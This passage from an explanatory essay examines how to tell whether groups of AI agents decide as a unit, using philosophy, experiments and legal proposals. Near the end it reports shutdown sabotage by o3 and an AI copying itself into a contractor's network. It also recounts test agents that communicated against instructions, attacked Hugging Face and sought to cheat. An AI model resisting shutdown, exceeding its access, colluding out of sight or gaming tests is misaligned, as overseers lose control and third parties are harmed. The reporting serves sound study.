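The third failure can reveal which agents share an operator, so it could help settle the question of the four accounts, but it cannot show whether people direct the agents. If an owner left instructions that an agent keeps following after losing contact, the first failure would have to last longer than those instructions stay useful.

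To use any of these failures as a test, researchers need to record beforehand which model and host each agent uses, and collect posts the same way throughout. They also need some unaffected agents for comparison, because activity on a new site can rise or fall a great deal in two days without any outage.

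## Judging whether a system decides as a unit

To judge whether a group decides as a unit, an experimenter has to look at its choices as well as how it is controlled. Suppose the next outage reveals that one person runs all four of the suspicious Moltbook accounts. They still might not decide as a unit, because a careless operator could let them contradict one another. Conversely, a brittle star can flee an irritant as one animal although no arm is in charge. Philosophers disagree about what else a group needs before it counts as an agent.

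### What makes a group an agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) takes a behavioural view, on which a group is an agent if treating it as one predicts what it does, regardless of what goes on in its members' minds. The group needs no leader, as in an improvising jazz band, and its members can have different aims, like the buyers and sellers in a market.

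Christian List and Philip Pettit require more. Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) summarises List as saying that an agent has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. In a company, these might be the accounts, the business plan, and staff who turn the two into orders. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) shows with an example that the members' opinions alone don't settle what such a group believes. In the example, three judges must grant a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession.

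| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the first trial use inadmissible evidence? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Did it use a forced confession? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Should there be a retrial? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If the judges vote on the retrial itself, it wins by two to one. If they vote on each ground separately, both grounds lose by two to one and there is no retrial. A court that held all three votes would contradict itself by ordering a retrial while rejecting both grounds for it, so it needs a procedure for keeping its judgements consistent. Critics reply that the judges' opinions and the voting rule fully explain the verdict without a group mind. That is true of any single verdict, but it means an experimenter has to investigate the rule as well as the judges' opinions.

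On Michael Bratman's account, people can share an intention without a group mind. Two people carrying a sofa share an intention if each intends that they carry it together, their plans fit (they can't both insist on walking forwards), each adjusts to the other, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Manuel Velasquez is more sceptical, arguing that only individuals with conscious minds have real intentions and that groups have them only in an "as-if" sense.

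| What a group needs | A useful intervention | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that a single goal predicts | Change what the group stands to gain, and check the predictions | What goes on inside the members |
| Beliefs and goals of its own (List and Pettit) | Change or delete an entry in the group's records, and see whether its actions change to match | Whether the entry works as a belief or only as a trigger |
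| Intentions that fit together (Bratman) | Make one member fail halfway, and see whether the others help or change their plans | Whether they intend the joint result or just follow a rule about helping |
| A conscious mind (Velasquez) | None | The whole question |

On any of these views, removing a member gives only weak evidence about whether a system decides as a unit. A string quartet can't play without its cellist, even if the four decide everything together. A bus queue continues when anyone leaves, though it makes no decisions as a group. Finding a controller doesn't settle the matter either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which applies List and Pettit's theory to AI, suggests that AI agents could form group agents by design or by accident, and considers both central and decentralised coordination.

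### When one agent can stand in for many

Jørgensen and colleagues use two tools to turn the behavioural view into a test. A *causal game* is a diagram of who decides what, how the results follow, what each agent wants, and how an agent's way of choosing would change if something else in the diagram changed. An *abstraction* is a simpler model that gives the same answers as a detailed one. To check an abstraction, a researcher makes a change in the detailed model and works out the result, then translates the change into the simple model and works out the result there. The two results must match for every change that the simple model covers.

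The main example is a common design for learning programs with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's only goal is to get a high prediction.

Suppose the actor can pull one of two levers. The right lever turns on a green light 80% of the time and a red one otherwise, and the left lever does the reverse. A reward follows the green light 90% of the time and the red light 10% of the time. An accurate critic will predict

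$$\text{right: } 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74, \qquad \text{left: } 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$$

so the actor pulls the right lever. If the experimenter swaps the rewards for the two lights, the predictions swap too, and the actor pulls the left lever. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities, so one reward-seeking agent is a valid abstraction of the pair. This solves a puzzle. Examined separately, neither part seems to have any reason to influence the lights, although the pair as a whole clearly does.

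The abstraction covers changes to the levers and rewards but not to the critic, which doesn't appear in the simple model. If the experimenter froze the critic's predictions and then swapped the rewards, the actor would keep pulling the wrong lever. This would show that the pair pursues the reward only because the critic updates its predictions, but it would not refute the abstraction.

Two agents can share a goal without acting as one. Suppose two friends both score 1 if they meet at the old café, 2 if they meet at the new one, and 0 if they miss each other. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new café. But if each friend makes the best response to what the other is doing, a pair that starts at the old café will stay there, because moving alone scores 0. If each instead assumes the other will follow, they will both go to the new one. Whether the pair acts as a unit therefore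 depends on how each agent reasons about the other, and an experimenter can test this by starting them at the old café.

#### Ruling out an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups cannot form a higher-level agent. Roughly, if each part keeps following the same rule whatever the experimenter changes about the rest of the system, the whole can't adapt how it chooses either. For example, ten robots might always head for the brightest light because the charger is usually there. If the experimenter moves the charger into the dark, they still head for the light, because they respond to where the light is and not to whether going there helps them.

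The proof requires the simple model to distinguish every input that the parts can distinguish. Suppose the robots always approach a bell and flee a siren, but the simple model records both as "noise". If the experimenter starts playing the siren more often, the group will seem to have changed its response to noise, although no robot has changed its rule.

Deciding as a unit is therefore a weaker condition than being an agent in this sense. A starling flock whose birds follow fixed rules can settle on one course using what different birds sense, but it would not count as an agent, at least over periods too short for learning or evolution to change the rules. Whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on how the experimenter draws the diagram. If the robots receive a radio message that the charger has moved, the experimenter could treat the message as another input to a fixed rule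 or as a change in the rule itself.

#### Five countries and three voting rules

Real groups will rarely match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close a group comes. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that voted on how much to pollute. Citizens differed in how much they gained from their own country's pollution and in how much the world's total pollution harmed them. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would then pollute. They compared this with a simple model in which each country was a single agent with one set of preferences. To translate citizens' preferences into a country's, they trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes and tested it on 500 more.

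| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error when predicting no change | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG): payments reward honest voting, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median: the country picks the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator: one citizen, drawn by lot, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

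Under the VCG rule, each country provably behaves exactly like a single agent, so the remaining 5% of the error must come from imperfect learning. Median voting came close to this. Under the random dictator rule, one citizen has sole charge of each decision, but the country can't be predicted as one agent because that citizen changes between decisions. If the same citizen always decided, the country would have that citizen's preferences.

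The score partly measures randomness, though, because no single prediction can match the result of a lottery. The comparison is also easy to beat. A model that ignored goals might have predicted the countries' choices just as well, in which case calling the countries agents would add nothing. For teams of AI agents, *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a suitable alternative model. Researchers can describe a social situation to a single agent as often as they like and measure its responses, and the paper investigates how far these measurements predict what a whole population will do. If a model built from them predicts a group's behaviour as well as a one-agent model does, the behavioural evidence doesn't favour either model.

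A more basic problem is that anything maximises a goal whose value is the same whatever happens. A stone on a beach does, and describing it this way is never wrong only because the description predicts nothing. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore count something as a non-trivial agent only if its way of choosing changes with its circumstances. Even then, an experimenter who picks the goal afterwards can find one to fit almost any behaviour. The experimenter has to write down the goal before the test, along with a change to which a group with that goal would respond differently than rival explanations predict. The theory also describes agents that have settled into stable strategies, so it is of little use for a group that is still learning.

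### Combining the evidence

No single kind of test can establish that a group decides as a unit and also where control lies. An experimenter could combine them like this:

1. State the claim narrowly. "These four agents decide together where to send the van" is testable, but "this team is an agent" is too vague.
2. Review the architecture, list the rival explanations and write down what each one predicts.
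3. Give different parts different pieces of information, and check whether the group's choice depends on the combination.
4. Remove the suspected controller, then replace it with a part that has another goal, and do the same to ordinary parts for comparison.
5. Trace how the information travels, by delaying or swapping messages or by looking inside the parts.
6. Change what the group stands to gain, and compare a one-agent model with a model built from the parts.

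If the results agree, they support a verdict about that behaviour under those conditions. The support is weaker if the tests could all have gone wrong for the same reason. For example, a second removal adds little evidence if it uses the same faulty script as the first.

If the results conflict, the experimenter needs to find an explanation that predicts all of them and then test it. Counting how many tests favour each side won't help.

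| Conflict | Possible explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The diagram shows a controller, but removing it changes nothing | A standby takes over, or the "controller" only passes on messages | Give its place to a part with a different goal |
| Removing a part stops the behaviour, but the others use no information from it | The part is like a battery | Hold its output constant |
| A one-agent model predicts well, but cutting the links changes nothing | The parts share an input | Give them different inputs |
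| The parts affect one another strongly, but their choices don't fit together | They are integrated without making a joint decision | Look for a narrower behaviour on which they do agree |

Sometimes two explanations fit the results of every feasible test. The evidence then supports only what they have in common, such as "the group decides as a unit, with or without a controller".

### Four bakeries and one van

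Suppose a company has four bakeries, each run by an AI agent, and one delivery van. Every evening, the agents exchange messages and choose which bakery the van will visit first. Agent 1 always posts the final plan, so the staff call it the boss. The company wants to know whether the agents decide as a unit, and whether agent 1 is in control.

All four agents run on the same model and read the same sales forecast, so they might agree without deciding anything together. But each sees only its own shop's shelves, and only agent 2 gets road reports. The van follows any plan that three agents approve. The architecture therefore allows three explanations: agent 1 decides, the agents decide jointly, or they all follow the forecast.

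The experimenters work in a simulated copy of the business. For 40 evenings, they vary whether shop 3 is short of bread, which only agent 3 can see, and whether the bridge to shop 3 is closed, which only agent 2 knows. The forecast stays the same. They count how often the van goes to shop 3 first:

| | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Shop 3 short of bread | 9 of 10 evenings | 1 of 10 |
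| Shop 3 well stocked | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The choice depends on both facts, and no agent had both at the start. The forecast alone can't explain a split as lopsided as nine against one, which would turn up only about once in 900 experiments if the bridge made no difference when shop 3 was short of bread.

Next, they silence agent 1 for ten evenings when its own shop needs nothing. Another agent posts the plan, and the van goes to the right shop on nine of the ten evenings. Silencing agent 4 gives the same result. Agent 1 could therefore still be a controller, but only if it has a backup.

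To test for that, they tell agent 1 to favour its own shop even when the shelves are full. The van goes there first on two evenings out of ten. When they give each of the other agents a similar preference, none gets its way more than three times. If agent 1 were in control and got its way 90% of the time, the chance of exactly two successes would be

$$\binom{10}{2} \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1^8 \approx 0.0000004$$

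If the agents decide jointly and an odd preference wins 20% of the time, the probability of the observed result would be about 0.3. This seems to favour a joint decision by more than 800,000 to 1.

That figure is far too extreme because it assumes the test worked as intended. A standby may have noticed agent 1 behaving strangely and taken over. If there was a 10% chance of this, the result would have a probability of about 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 even with agent 1 normally in control, so the evidence favours a joint decision by only 10 to 1. If agent 1's habit of posting the plan had made a controller with a standby seem twice as likely as a joint decision before the test, the odds would now be 5 to 1 in favour of a joint decision.

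Finally, the experimenters delay agent 1's messages by ten minutes. According to the code, another agent takes over agent 1's job only after agent 1 has been silent for half an hour. On nine evenings out of ten, the other three settle on the right shop before agent 1 has read anything. They do this through messages in which agents whose shops are short claim the van, agent 2 reports the closed bridge, and agents with weaker claims withdraw.

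This would be strong evidence by itself, but the two tests could have failed for the same reason. A standby quick enough to have spoiled the previous test might also have taken over within ten minutes. If there was an even chance of that, the delay test only doubles the odds, to 10 to 1.

The company also wants to know whether the team counts as an agent on the behavioural view. The experimenters announce that a hotel now buys its bread from shop 4, so a late delivery there costs five times as much. A model of a single agent that minimises the total loss correctly predicts the van's first stop on 17 of 20 evenings, and a model built from each agent's separate answers does so on 16. The team therefore behaves like a single agent with a sensible goal, but the company could predict its behaviour about as well without treating it as one.

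The four agents decide as a unit where the van goes first (about 95% confidence), and none of them controls the choice (about 90%). The first conclusion would be wrong if the van still reached the right shop after the experimenters cut every message between the agents, because each agent must then be getting the information some other way. The second would be wrong if one agent's preference, introduced too gradually for the others to notice, regularly decided where the van went. Neither conclusion covers how the agents set their prices.

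### Counting agents for the law

If the van's route causes an accident, a court may need to know how many agents chose it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a harder case in *How to Count AIs* (2026). An AI assistant offers to speed up a home's internet connection and makes seventeen copies of itself. They work with agents that run on other companies' models, some of which soon cease to exist. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The story might involve one AI actor, eighteen, or many more.

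Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a responsible human. "Thick" identification sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can deter the AIs themselves. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need both, because even careful owners can't foresee or monitor everything their agents do. Similarly, the law can punish both a violent employee and a negligent employer.

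A story about identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrates why the number of agents matters. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose both twins are satisfied as long as either gets what she wants. Then Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to punish both twins as if they were one agent.

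An experimenter could distinguish these cases by penalising one copy of an AI and watching whether the others change their behaviour. Arbel and colleagues cite related experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models care what happens to their copies. The evidence is weak, because a change of wording can affect a model for many reasons. A better test would be to tell the model that a copy will survive and vary only whether that copy will finish the same task.

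Even a clear result might not be enough for legal purposes. The bakery agents decide as a unit about the van but may compete over everything else, so a court could count one agent for a road accident and four for a price dispute. Arbel and colleagues want units that last and doubt anyone can find them by inspection. Agents can copy themselves, merge, change piece by piece or vanish, and two that behave alike may have different goals.

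Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its official acts would need a secure digital certificate. The AIs running it would have a strong reason to give access only to AIs that shared their goals, since others might waste the money or break the law. A-corps that chose badly would tend to go out of business. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like coherent agents, so courts could hold the A-corp liable without counting the AIs inside it.

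This is an ingenious way to avoid the problem, but it depends on a prediction about how AIs would respond to incentives. A certificate also identifies only which A-corp authorised an act, not which AIs inside it made the decision. That may be enough for compensation, since courts already hold companies liable without settling whether a company has a mind, and Fourie argues that legal and moral agency should be kept separate for AI systems too. The certificate is less useful for working out which agents to correct or shut down.

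### Blaming the visible coordinator

When a group does harm, the member that gave the most visible orders is an obvious suspect. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. One agent handed out hundreds of jobs, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) called it "the new boss".

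By contrast, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and found that it was not a primary coordinator of the attack. Still, of 30 agents they picked at random, 9 had at some point received work traceable to it. Neither figure measures control, because an agent can ignore an assignment or might have done the same work without one.

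In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) uses this case to warn that people may blame a visible leader who was not the main source of what a group did. He argues that leadership on the board was a role that the network of agents produced, and that it outlasted the agents that filled it. Wijk and colleagues describe an episode that fits this account. When an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, a teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and took over when no agent objected.

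The incident also included something like a removal test. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The loss of the coordinators could have caused the drop, but so could the loss of many ordinary agents, or the fact that the attack had produced little that helped the agents cheat on their test. A fair comparison would need a similar group that lost as many ordinary agents but kept its coordinators.

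Blaming the whole group also has problems. Grinbaum points out that its membership kept changing, and that it had no unified way of making decisions and no mechanism for holding it responsible. He therefore thinks it fell short of being an agent in the way a company can be. He also warns that talk of a "rogue AI collective" may draw attention away from the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents, whose choices mattered however the agents were organised. For example, an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks in the test were impossible to solve as instructed, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.
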